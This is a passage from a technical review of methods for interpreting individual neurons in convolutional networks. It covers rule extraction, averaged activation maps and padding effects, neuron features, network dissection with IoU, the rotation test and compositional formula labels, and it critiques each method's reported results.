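| 5 kinds of room | 85 | 65, 63, 171 | 67, 64, 131 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70 | 39, 36, 208 | 46, 42, 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 73, 73, 626 | 75, 75, 418 |

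NeSyFOLD's rules are shorter in every row, but the comparison is rough because the two methods explained different trained networks. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its results from earlier papers. The table gives network accuracies only for NeSyFOLD's networks. The fall from the top of the table to the bottom is more informative than the gap between the methods. With ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules disagree with the network on more than half of the images, so they can hardly count as an explanation of it. Retraining the network so that only a few neurons respond to each class shortened the rules for five kinds of room from 131 conditions to 30, with a fidelity of 70 per cent.

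These rules also explain the class rather than the neuron's activity. For example, "X₅₄ implies class 2" describes how well the activity of neuron X₅₄ predicts class 2. Only rules with the neuron as their conclusion, such as those of Odense and d'Avila Garcez or ERIC's rules between two convolutional layers, describe what makes it active.

### Rules that move with the filter

A rule about fixed pixels does not fit a convolutional neuron well, because the neuron applies the same weights everywhere. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2020), in *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, solve this by writing rules in relative positions. For a 3 × 3 filter, a rule might be

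(x₆ ∧ ¬x₈) ∨ x₉

where x₆ is the sixth pixel under the filter, wherever the filter happens to be. The rule slides over the image as the filter does and gives a true or false value at each position. Its possible length depends on the size of the filter and not on the size of the image. These are first-order rules because x₆ is a variable that refers to a new pixel at every step.

The method needs a binary network, whose neurons can output only two values. Dithering, which imitates grey with a pattern of black and white dots, makes the input binary too. After training, Burkhardt and colleagues cut the images into patches and record the neuron's output for each patch. They then search for a formula with a fixed number k of alternatives that reproduces these outputs. The search starts from a random formula and picks a patch that the formula gets wrong. It removes conditions from one alternative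 if the formula is false where it should be true, and adds a condition if the formula is true where it should be false. A max-pooling layer needs no search, since the maximum of binary values is the same as "or". The formulas for the next layer take the first formulas' outputs as input, so the chain of formulas runs without the network.

They tested networks with two convolutional layers that separated one class from the rest on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). With k = 40, the rules agreed with the network more often than formulas learnt only from its inputs and predictions, though the advantage was slight on CIFAR10. The paper reports agreement and accuracy only in graphs.

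The conclusions about accuracy are less certain. According to the paper's text, the network was not significantly better than the rules on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but its table gives p-values of 0.00 for these comparisons, which would mean it was. In the same table, only two of the six comparisons between the layer-by-layer rules and the simpler formulas are significant.

Burkhardt and colleagues also question the preference for short rules. When k was small, their formulas often depended on a single pixel, which may be enough to tell one class from another but shows almost nothing of the pattern. They got recognisable pictures of digits by adding up 150 alternatives, with a filter as large as the image.

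### Rules for a class from one chosen layer

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, avoid the chain by choosing one layer and looking for the neurons that best separate each class from the others. For every neuron and class, they find the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the measure that Bau and colleagues used for their "airplane" neuron. The best few neurons for a class become its predicates, which are literals with a threshold specific to that class.

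Each input in the class then produces a pattern of true and false predicates. With four predicates, the patterns might be 1111, 1110 and 1101. The first rule for the class is "one of these three patterns occurs", and a decision tree reduces it to the conditions that matter. A separate step explains each predicate in terms of the input, for instance with another decision tree over the input variables.

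Geng and colleagues tested NeuroLogic on small fully connected networks and on DistilBERT, a language model, but not on a convolutional network. On a dataset of telescope signals, it reached 90.8 per cent fidelity with 6 clauses (alternatives) that had an average of 3.6 conditions. ECLAIRE, a layer-by-layer method, reached 87.4 per cent with 392 clauses.

High accuracy can also make short rules look better than they are. On data from breast cancer patients, NeuroLogic used an average of 3.6 clauses and was 90.7 per cent accurate. But only 8.7 per cent of these patients have the rarer of the two tumour types, so always predicting the more common type would be about 91 per cent accurate.

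### Layers that give short and faithful rules

To compare layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained three networks on MNIST, each with two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 neurons and an output layer. They took each layer's inputs from the network itself, so that errors in the rules for one layer could not affect the next. In the two networks they trained end to end, only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate. When they compared output layers for three datasets, a small penalty reduced the complexity of the MNIST rules from 0.7 to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 98.7 per cent. The results for clothing were similar.

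These accuracies are for single output neurons. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, so a rule that never predicted a 7 would already be right about 90 per cent of the time. The rules do much better than that, but the margin is smaller than it would seem from the 98.7 per cent figure alone.

In both networks the dense layer was the hardest to explain. Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute this to its many inputs that matter little individually but a lot together. For example, if a neuron had one input with weight 1 and a hundred with weight 0.05, leaving out any one of the hundred would hardly change the sum, but together they could contribute five times as much as the first. An M-of-N rule counts every literal equally, so it must either leave out the inputs with small weights or overstate their effect.

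The simplicity and accuracy of the rules also depend on the activation function and the training method. For the same error, rules were simpler when the network used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, instead of the ReLU. In the third network, whose lower layers had first learnt to reconstruct the images without labels, the output layer had no accurate rules at any level of complexity. The last layer therefore often has an advantage, but not in every network.

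Other methods also do best near the output. ERIC's fidelity generally rose from the eighth to the thirteenth convolutional layer, with an extra peak at the tenth, just before pooling. When Townsend and colleagues chained rules through several layers, accuracy fell with each extra layer and the program grew exponentially. Odense (2019) explains in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* that accuracy falls because errors in one layer's rules pass upwards and compound. In the language model, the accuracy of NeuroLogic's rules rose from 39 per cent in the first layer to 80.58 per cent in the sixth, almost equal to the model's own 80.59 per cent. Similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, though, because the rules and the model can misclassify different texts.

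The results from ERIC and NeuroLogic measure how well a layer's neurons predict the class, which is a poor guide to how well rules explain the neurons themselves. An edge detector in the first layer may follow a short rule over pixels and still be nearly useless for recognising a street. The discouraging layer-by-layer results of Odense and d'Avila Garcez are more relevant to explaining a single neuron in a middle layer.

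Fidelity also depends on the test images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images of digits so that the network misclassified every one. Their most complex rules classified 376 of them correctly. That may be useful for robustness, but it means the rules and the network gave different answers on at least those images.

### Giving the literals a meaning

One of ERIC's rules is "LW and not SG imply street", where LW and SG are arbitrary codes for two neurons. The rule can be perfectly faithful and still explain little to a person who doesn't know what activates them. Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training images with the highest norm for each neuron and chose names by hand. The rule became "crowd and no grass imply street", which is sensible if the only alternatives are desert and forest roads. Some neurons were hard to name. The top images for one of them had little in common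 except something in the centre, such as a car, a lake or planks of wood, and they gave it the makeshift label "TreesMisc".

Padalkar and colleagues automated this step with images in which people had marked every object. For the ten images with the highest norm, they keep the area where the neuron is active and measure what fraction of it each object fills. The neuron's label includes every object whose score is close to the best, so if cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the label is "cabinets1 door1". They call the score IoU, but they divide the overlap by the active area alone. A neuron that is active on only a small part of a bed can therefore get a perfect score for "bed".

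Some labels name several objects because polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, consider such neurons a serious complication for any analysis of single neurons. We cannot tell from a rule which of the meanings applied to a given image, because the rule's literal is true for any of them.

To check their labels, Padalkar and colleagues looked at test images that the rules classified correctly and at the neurons active in the rule. They counted a label as right if at least one of its objects was visible in the active area. As expected, the score rose as they allowed more objects into each label, since a label with more objects is more likely to include one that is visible.

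Labels taken from the strongest images can also mislead because, with ERIC's thresholds, a literal can be true of a large share of all images, while its name comes from only ten. "Crowd" in a rule therefore means "more activation than average in a neuron whose strongest images show crowds". Negated literals have the same problem. ERIC's rules and the network both misclassified one forest road as a desert road, under a rule that requires grass and no trees. The photograph contained trees, but probably too few to push the tree neurons above their thresholds. Before relying on a name in a rule, a reader should look at images just above and just below the threshold, where the literal changes from false to true.

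## Averaging activation maps and image patches

Under the rules in the previous section, a neuron gets its name from the ten images that activate it most strongly. Averaging uses many more images by combining them, or the neuron's responses to them, into a single map, number or picture. Researchers use at least four such averages, which are easy to confuse.

As before, a(x, p) is the activation at position p of image x, and s(x) is the summary activation. The average activation map over all n images of the probing dataset is

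Ā(p) = (a(x₁, p) + … + a(xₙ, p)) / n

It has one value for each position, just like the map for a single image. A conditional average map uses the same formula but includes only a chosen set S of images, for example those with s(x) > T or those of one class:

Ā_S(p) = (sum of a(x, p) over the images in S) / (number of images in S)

The class mean is a single number for each class c:

m_c = (sum of s(x) over the images of class c) / (number of images of class c)

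The fourth average consists of pixel colours instead of activations. It takes N patches I₁ to I_N, cut from the images where the neuron was most active, and gives each a weight w:

P = (w₁I₁ + … + w_N I_N) / N

### Thresholds before and after averaging

Suppose an activation map has two positions, left and right. In half of the images, the neuron's activation is 4.0 on the left and 0 on the right, and in the other half it is the reverse. The average activation map is 2.0 at both positions, although no single image produces that map. Selecting images by their maximum activation makes no difference, because the maximum is 4.0 in every image.

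If we apply a threshold of 3 to this average map, no position counts as active. If we instead apply the threshold to each image's map and then average the ones and zeros, we get 0.5 on each side, which is how often each side is active. No threshold on the average map can recover this frequency, because the fours and zeros have already been averaged into twos.

Even the frequencies don't show whether the two sides are active in the same images. Another neuron might give 4.0 on both sides in half of the images and 0 on both sides in the rest. It has the same average map, the same frequencies and the same standard deviation of 2.0 at each position as the first neuron. We can tell the two apart only by looking at both positions together, for instance by sorting each neuron's maps into two groups of similar maps before averaging. The first neuron then gives the averages (4, 0) and (0, 4), and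 the second gives (4, 4) and (0, 0).

The standard deviation is more useful than the average for finding rare strong responses. If a neuron outputs 100 at some position in one image out of a hundred and 0 there in all the others, its average at that position is 1.0, the same as for a neuron that always outputs 1.0. The standard deviation is about 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a map of the standard deviation is worth plotting next to the average map.

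### Preferred positions and border effects

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, averaged the activation maps of each of 512 neurons in a traffic-light detector over a test set of road scenes. One neuron's average map was bright mainly in the top half of the image, and another's mainly in the area of the street.

The second neuron isn't necessarily tuned to the bottom of the picture. A neuron that responds to asphalt anywhere would produce the same map if the photographs always show the road at the bottom. A bright centre is just as ambiguous. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) reports that most of the commonly used datasets have too many objects in the middle of the image. One way to find out is to shift the images or turn them upside down and see whether the bright area moves with the content.

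Both average maps also contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes. To isolate them, Alsallakh and colleagues gave the network an image of only zeros. The first layer's average was constant, but from the second layer on the edge values differed from the rest, because padding puts zeros next to values that the biases have made non-zero. These deviations grew thicker with each layer and spread inwards. Because of them, the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7 per cent when it lay in the affected band, but a high score when the researchers shifted the image up or down. With padding that mirrors the values at the edge, the detector could find traffic lights in the former blind spot.

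An average can also hide border effects, so Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, compared whole distributions. For each neuron, they collected the activations along each of the four borders and in the centre, and measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Ordinary edge detectors also respond to padding because it looks like an edge, so they made a second comparison using only the highest or lowest activations in the centre, as many as there are along one border.

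With a cut-off of 0.5 for both comparisons, 2.0 per cent of the neurons in ResNet-50, 2.7 per cent in MobileNetV3 and 1.7 per cent in GoogLeNet counted as padding-aware. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. Lowering it to 0.4 in ResNet-50 raised the number of padding-aware neurons from 81 to 193.

The activations of one of these neurons had two peaks on the left and right borders, at about −10 and −4, which the paper attributes to the neuron's behaviour in the corners. A mean would fall between the peaks and describe neither. Comparing distributions avoids this problem, but the test missed another neuron, which was active along the second row from the top, because it treats that row as part of the centre. The neuron's activation maps show the line clearly. Its filter no longer touches the padding in that row, so the information about the border must have come from an earlier layer.

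### Class means as a description

Listing a neuron's class means side by side can describe what it responds to. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) does this in a visual tool called CNNVis. For a network trained on CIFAR10, each neuron gets a list of ten numbers, one for each class. The tool draws the lists as a coloured matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each class, and groups neurons with similar lists.

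Such a list can only describe a neuron in terms of the available classes. When an expert used CNNVis to compare automobiles with trucks, he found that the lower layers had learnt to detect parts common to both, such as wheels. A wheel detector would have high mean activations for both classes, but so would a neuron that responds to roads, and a reader could not distinguish the two from the means alone.

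Class means can also show at what depth a network separates two classes. Sayyed and Restuccia (2025), in *SINF*, took the mean of each activation map in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR100, then averaged these means over all images of a class. The distance between the resulting patterns for otters and seals was 0.028 in the 40th convolutional layer and 0.111 in the 49th.

Another experiment, on VGG-16, replaced the class mean with a frequency. It counted a neuron as active on an image if the neuron's mean activation exceeded 70 per cent of its range, and tagged each neuron with the 20 classes that activated it most often. A few very strong responses can raise a class mean without making the neuron active often, so frequencies and means can disagree. CIFAR100 has only 100 classes, and even a neuron that responds to a single class gets 20 of them as tags. "Dolphin" and "whale" shared more neurons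 than "dolphin" and "table", but even if the tags were random, any two classes would share about 11 per cent of the neurons that carry either tag.

### The neuron feature

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, averaged the image patches themselves and called the result the neuron feature. They studied VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers of 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 neurons, using ImageNet's training photographs. The procedure for each neuron is as follows:

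1. Find the images with the highest activations and crop each to the receptive field behind its peak. The crops are 7 pixels wide in the first layer and 27, 75, 107 and 139 in the others.
2. Keep crops whose activation is at least 70 per cent of the neuron's maximum, up to a limit of 100.
3. Give each crop the weight w = a / a_max, its activation divided by that maximum.
4. Multiply every crop by its weight, add them up pixel by pixel, and divide by 100.

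The weights lie between 0.7 and 1, so the result is close to a plain average. Followed exactly as written, the last step makes the picture darker if fewer than 100 crops qualify. Dividing by the sum of the weights would avoid this.

Cropping around the peak removes much of the left-right problem, because a pattern ends up in roughly the same place in the crop wherever it occurred in the photograph. In the first layer, the neuron features show edges of various orientations, widths and colours. In the second layer they show textures, blobs, bars and curves, and in deeper layers they show recognisable flowers, cars, and faces of dogs and people.

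Other neuron features are blurred, which means that the crops differ a lot. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that these neurons may belong to a distributed code, in which many neurons represent an object together. There are also simpler possible explanations, since a neuron that responds to dogs' heads in any pose would give a blurred average, as would a polysemantic neuron with two clear patterns. One can often tell these cases apart by looking at the individual crops, but not from the blur alone.

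### Indices for colour and class

The colour selectivity index comes from the neuron feature. Rafegas and colleagues describe its pixels in an opponent colour space, which has one axis for intensity and two for colour. They then find the first principal component v, the direction in which the pixels vary most, and measure its angle to the intensity axis b:

α = arccos(b · v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖)) / 90°

If the pixels differ only in brightness, the angle is 0° and the index is 0. An angle of 45° gives an index of 0.5, and the maximum of 1 means the main variation is purely in colour. The calculation gives more weight to pixels on which the crops agree.

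About 40 per cent of the neurons in the first layer were colour-selective, compared with 30 per cent in the second and around 20 per cent in deeper layers. Averaging may partly explain this apparent decline. If a neuron responds to red peppers and green peppers but not to grey ones, the colours partly cancel out in the average and the index is low, even though colour matters to the neuron. The index can also overstate the importance of colour. A neuron that responds to the shape of ladybirds will have a red neuron feature because ladybirds are red.

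Changing the colours is therefore a better test. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, measured colour tuning with both original ImageNet photographs and synthetic versions of them, and concluded that colour and shape are strongly entangled in deeper layers. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, examined AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 and found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer, which is also evidence against a simple decline in colour sensitivity with depth.

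The class selectivity index uses the labels of the N strongest crops and not the averaged picture. Each class gets a share f_c, the sum of the weights of its crops divided by the sum of all the weights. M is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen total, and the index is

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

The score is 1 if all N crops come from one class and 0 if every crop comes from a different class. With N = 100 crops from 40 classes, it is 60/99, or about 0.61.

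The experiments used a total of 1, so every class counted, however rare. Suppose 81 of one neuron's crops show ladybirds and the other 19 come from 19 different classes, while another neuron has five crops from each of 20 classes. Both neurons have M = 20 and an index of 0.81. If the total were 0.8 and the weights equal, the first neuron would score 1 and the second 0.85.

Class selectivity rose with depth. About 5 per cent of the neurons in the third layer were quite selective. In the fifth layer, more than half had an index above 0.6, and 20 per cent had crops from fewer than 20 classes. By comparison, 100 random ImageNet photographs would come from about 95 classes. But the index covers only the 100 strongest images out of more than a million, so Rafegas and colleagues overstate the result when they write that fewer than 40 classes activate a neuron with an index above 0.6.

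### Averaging occlusion maps

The crops for a neuron feature cover the whole receptive field, although a deep neuron uses only part of it. Zhou and colleagues estimated that part by covering small patches of the strongest images, as described in the first section. For image k, let p_k be the location of the highest activation and D_k(q) the change in activation when a patch covers location q. The average over K images is

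R(u) = (D₁(p₁ + u) + … + D_K(p_K + u)) / K

where u is the distance and direction from the peak. Adding p_k is what centres the maps. Without this step, a lamp on the left of one photograph and on the right of another would leave two faint spots, and the neuron would seem to depend on a much larger area than it does.

The patches moved in steps of three pixels. These are the average widths of the estimated regions, in pixels:

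| AlexNet layer | Theoretical receptive field | Trained on scenes | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The gap widens with depth, as Luo and colleagues predicted from the number of paths through the network. Neurons also differ from one another, with a spread of about 20 pixels around the last two averages, so a width of 72 is only a rough guide for any one neuron.

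*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) describes a variant that covers one part of the image at a time with a patch and sums the absolute changes over the whole activation map. The sum measures how much the covered part affects the neuron across all positions, rather than identifying the region responsible for a single peak.

### Clustering before averaging

When a neuron responds to several kinds of image, a separate average for each kind is more informative than one for all of them. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) took the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000 images, that most strongly activated a neuron, and described each by the activations of all the neurons in the same layer. They reduced these descriptions to two dimensions with methods that keep similar images close together, divided them into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 images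 nearest the centre of each cluster. They used these averages as starting points for optimised images.

The clusters for the "bell pepper" output neuron separated red, yellow and green peppers, and single peppers from groups. In the first two convolutional layers of Nguyen and colleagues' version of AlexNet, a neuron's clusters looked much the same. From the third layer on they differed, at first in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers also in the number and kind of objects. Nguyen and colleagues picked the published examples by hand to show variety, so we can't judge from them how common such neurons are.

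The number of clusters was also chosen by hand, and finding the right number automatically remained an open problem. The method returns ten averages for every neuron, even one that responds only to red spots. The ten averages therefore may not represent ten different patterns, which a reader can check by comparing the images across clusters.

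## Matching a neuron to labelled concepts with network dissection

Somebody still has to describe an average picture in words, and two people may describe it differently. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this step with a calculation. It uses images in which every concept is already marked, compares the marked areas with the areas where the neuron is active, and names the neuron after the concept that overlaps best.

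### The labelled images

The images come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labelled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has six kinds of label:

| Kind | Example | Labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 |
| Object | flower | 584 | 491 |
| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 |
| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 |
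| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 |

Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. People drew outlines for most of the other labels, but a program assigned a colour label to every pixel. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped words such as "left" and "top", so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". They left out labels with fewer than ten images. The numbers in the table add up to 1,376, but the extended account by Zhou and colleagues gives 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one kind of label.

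### From activations to a label

The procedure for one neuron has five steps:

1. Run all Broden images through the network and record the neuron's activation maps.
2. Set the threshold T so that the neuron is active at 0.5 per cent of positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label masks and mark the pixels at or above T.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled, and the pixels that are active, labelled or both. Add up each count over all images and divide the first total by the second. The result is the IoU.
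5. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU. If this IoU is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for the concept.

In symbols, with M(x) for the active pixels in image x and L(x) for the pixels with the concept's label:

IoU = (sum of |M(x) ∩ L(x)|) / (sum of |M(x) ∪ L(x)|)

Suppose a neuron is active on 500 pixels, 1,500 pixels have the label "water", and 200 pixels are in both groups. The union has 500 + 1,500 − 200 = 1,800 pixels, with the 200 subtracted so that the shared pixels are counted only once. The IoU is 200/1,800, or about 0.11. Water makes up 200/500, or 40 per cent, of the active area, and the neuron covers 200/1,500, or about 13 per cent, of the water.

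Because the division comes after the addition, large areas count for more. For example, the 1,800 pixels in the union might come from two images. In one, the neuron covers a pond of 100 pixels perfectly. In the other, it is active on 400 pixels, only 100 of which lie in a lake of 1,400 pixels. The IoUs for the two images are 1 and 100/1,700, or 0.06, with an average of 0.53, but the IoU for the whole dataset is 200/1,800, or 0.11.

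The source collections have different kinds of label, so Bau and colleagues compute the IoU for a texture only on images with texture labels, and do the same for the other kinds. A neuron can therefore be labelled "chequered" based only on photographs of textures, regardless of how it responds to street scenes. This may explain why the method labelled a neuron in AlexNet's fourth layer "chequered" while people called it a detector of windows.

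The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. With the same 500 active pixels and 1,500 water pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough, so about 85 per cent of the active area could lie outside the water. But the cut-off is still well above chance. If a neuron's active pixels were scattered at random, the IoU with a concept that fills 5 per cent of the images would be about 0.005. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

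Even the neurons chosen as illustrations overlap only moderately with their concepts. The best matches in a ResNet-152 trained on Places365 had IoUs of 0.293 for trains, 0.216 for dogs and 0.142 for houses. A neuron in GoogLeNet had an IoU of 0.152 for "dog", nearly four times the cut-off, but it is also active on horses. Step 5 keeps only the best concept, so the neuron's label omits horses.

### Agreement with human descriptions

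To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier version of the Places data with 205 categories. People had already described its neurons in short phrases after looking at the image patches that activated them most. New raters saw 15 images for each neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase fitted most of them. The comparison includes only neurons whose human description the raters had accepted as valid. Zhou and colleagues break these neurons down by type:

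| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Neurons with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
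| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. The automatic labels are best in the last layer, where raters accepted 75 per cent of them for object neurons but only 39 per cent for texture neurons. Raters accepted 96 per cent of human descriptions of the same texture neurons, so these neurons did have a recognisable pattern, but the automatic labels often did not describe it.

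The 71 per cent for the last layer excludes the 62 neurons without a valid description. If none of their labels were right, the figure for the whole layer would be about 54 per cent. The raters also saw only the regions with the highest activations.

### Comparing networks

Bau and colleagues count a layer's unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one of its neurons detects. Ten neurons that all detect beds add one to this count. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161 (a network that passes each layer's output to many later layers), VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on ImageNet, probably because recognising a kitchen or a street involves many different objects.

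Zhou and colleagues caution that this count may favour large networks. In the layer they examined, ResNet-152 has 2,048 neurons and AlexNet has 256, so ResNet-152 has eight times as many chances to match a concept. VGG-16 did best relative to its number of neurons. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons, many more concepts had a detector, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more.

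What a network learns also depends on its task. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect if its input contained no colour. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors and few object detectors.

Retraining a network can reveal that a neuron's label fits only loosely. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365. Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Most of the other 117 changed to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour. One, for example, changed from white dogs to waterfalls. The label "white dog" may have been accurate on the available images, but the later change suggests that the neuron's response depended on whiteness as much as on the dog.

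### The rotation test

Naming single neurons makes sense only if neurons are special in some way, and *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) argued that they are not. The paper compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that scored highest on random mixtures of neurons, starting with a network for handwritten digits. The images for a random mixture had just as much in common, for example a round stroke at the top.

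Bau and colleagues tested this claim by mixing the neurons of a layer. At each position, the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer give 256 numbers, which form a vector r. The test multiplies r by a random rotation matrix Q:

r′ = Q r

Each number in r′ is a weighted sum of all 256 original activations. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/16 in size, and no single neuron contributes most of the sum. The rotation loses no information, because the transpose Qᵀ reverses it (QᵀQr = r). A network that applies Qᵀ to r′ and then continues as before gives the same outputs as the original.

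The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, it would have replaced some concepts with others and left their number about the same. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the amount of rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both.

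They also found that the images that most strongly activated one random mixture consistently showed heads, but that its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads. Top images can therefore look coherent even when a mixture is a poor detector, which probably explains the earlier result.

The test compares neurons with random mixtures, not the best possible ones, so a combination of five neurons might still match "dog" better than any single neuron does. Methods such as Net2Vec search for these combinations. The test also counts detectors in a layer and cannot confirm the label of any particular neuron. It does not show whether the network needs its detectors, which Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 by ablation.

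Bau and colleagues conclude that a network can work equally well without interpretable neurons. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the rotated network first undoes the rotation and so recreates the original neurons. Zhou and colleagues went further and retrained the upper layers from scratch, reaching 51.7 per cent accuracy with rotated input and 51.9 per cent without rotation. But the first of these layers computes weighted sums of its inputs, so its weights can include the inverse rotation Qᵀ, and one would expect nearly equal accuracy.

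The activation function seems to be what makes single neurons special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' own directions from all others. This may encourage the network to align its features with those directions, but does not guarantee it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test and found that rotation reduced the number of detectors in a normal ResNet-50, but not where there was no activation function, either in a modified ResNet-50 or in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. In one layer of the modified network, the number even rose. It is therefore worth checking whether an activation function follows a layer before naming its neurons.

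Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, may also reduce the number of detectors. An AlexNet trained with it had far fewer detectors than the ordinary version, though its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 against 50.0 per cent). Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its features during training. However, networks with batch normalisation don't always have few detectors, since ResNets use it too and had the most.

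### Formulas instead of single concepts

Network dissection gives a neuron that is active on both dogs and horses only one of the two names. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allow labels to be combined with OR, AND and NOT. "Dog OR horse" covers the pixels of both concepts, "water AND blue" covers the pixels that have both labels, and "water AND NOT blue" covers water of any other colour. They then compute the IoU using the area covered by the combination instead of the area of a single concept.

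A formula can improve the fit in the earlier example, where the neuron is active on 500 pixels and its IoU with "water" is 200/1,800. Suppose another 300 pixels are labelled "river" and the neuron is active on 100 of them. For "water OR river", the shared area is 300 pixels and the union is 500 + 1,800 − 300 = 2,000, so the IoU rises to 0.15. Now suppose 900 of the 1,800 water and river pixels are blue, and the neuron is active on only 20 of those. For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the IoU is 280/(500 + 900 − 280) = 0.25. Mu and Andreas found this formula for neuron 483 in a ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer residual network, but the pixel counts here are invented.

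There are too many formulas to try them all. With the roughly 1,200 concepts in Broden, three ways of attaching each new concept and a limit of three concepts, there are about 15 billion, counting equivalent ones separately. Mu and Andreas therefore use a beam search:

1. Rank all single concepts by IoU and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept and every operator.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and extend them again, up to a maximum length.

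They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes from Places365. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 per cent, and longer formulas raised it little further. One neuron that network dissection had labelled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, reached 0.17 with a list of sports grounds that includes baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields. The label "bullring" was misleadingly specific, since the neuron responds to sports grounds in general.

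Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 random neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 88 had learnt a meaningful combination of concepts and the other 40 were polysemantic. For 50 of the 88, the words in the formula were clearly related, as in a formula about towers. For another 28, the words were not clearly related, but the images had something in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formulas for the last ten described specialised versions of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

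### Contrived formulas

When formulas are allowed to be longer, they can fit better by accident. A limit of ten concepts still allows any formula of three, so with an exhaustive search, raising the limit could never lower the best IoU on the same images. Part of the 68 per cent gain may therefore come from peculiarities of the probing dataset, and only a test on new images could show how much.

Long formulas also make neurons look more specialised than they are. When each label was a single concept, 58 per cent of the labels in the ResNet-18 applied to more than one neuron, and "pool table" applied to 15. With three concepts, 97 per cent of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all of them were. But there are billions of possible formulas, so two similar neurons would rarely get the same one, which makes unique formulas weak evidence for the specialisation that Mu and Andreas infer from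 them.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating whether their formulas reflect what the model does. Mu and Andreas did edit some photographs by hand, including one for a neuron that contributes to the class "swimming hole" and whose formula describes water that is not blue. When they coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". This fits the formula, but the same change occurred in several other networks trained on the same data, so it may reflect how swimming holes and grottoes look in the training photographs more than anything about this neuron. A direct test would record the neuron's activation before and after the edit.

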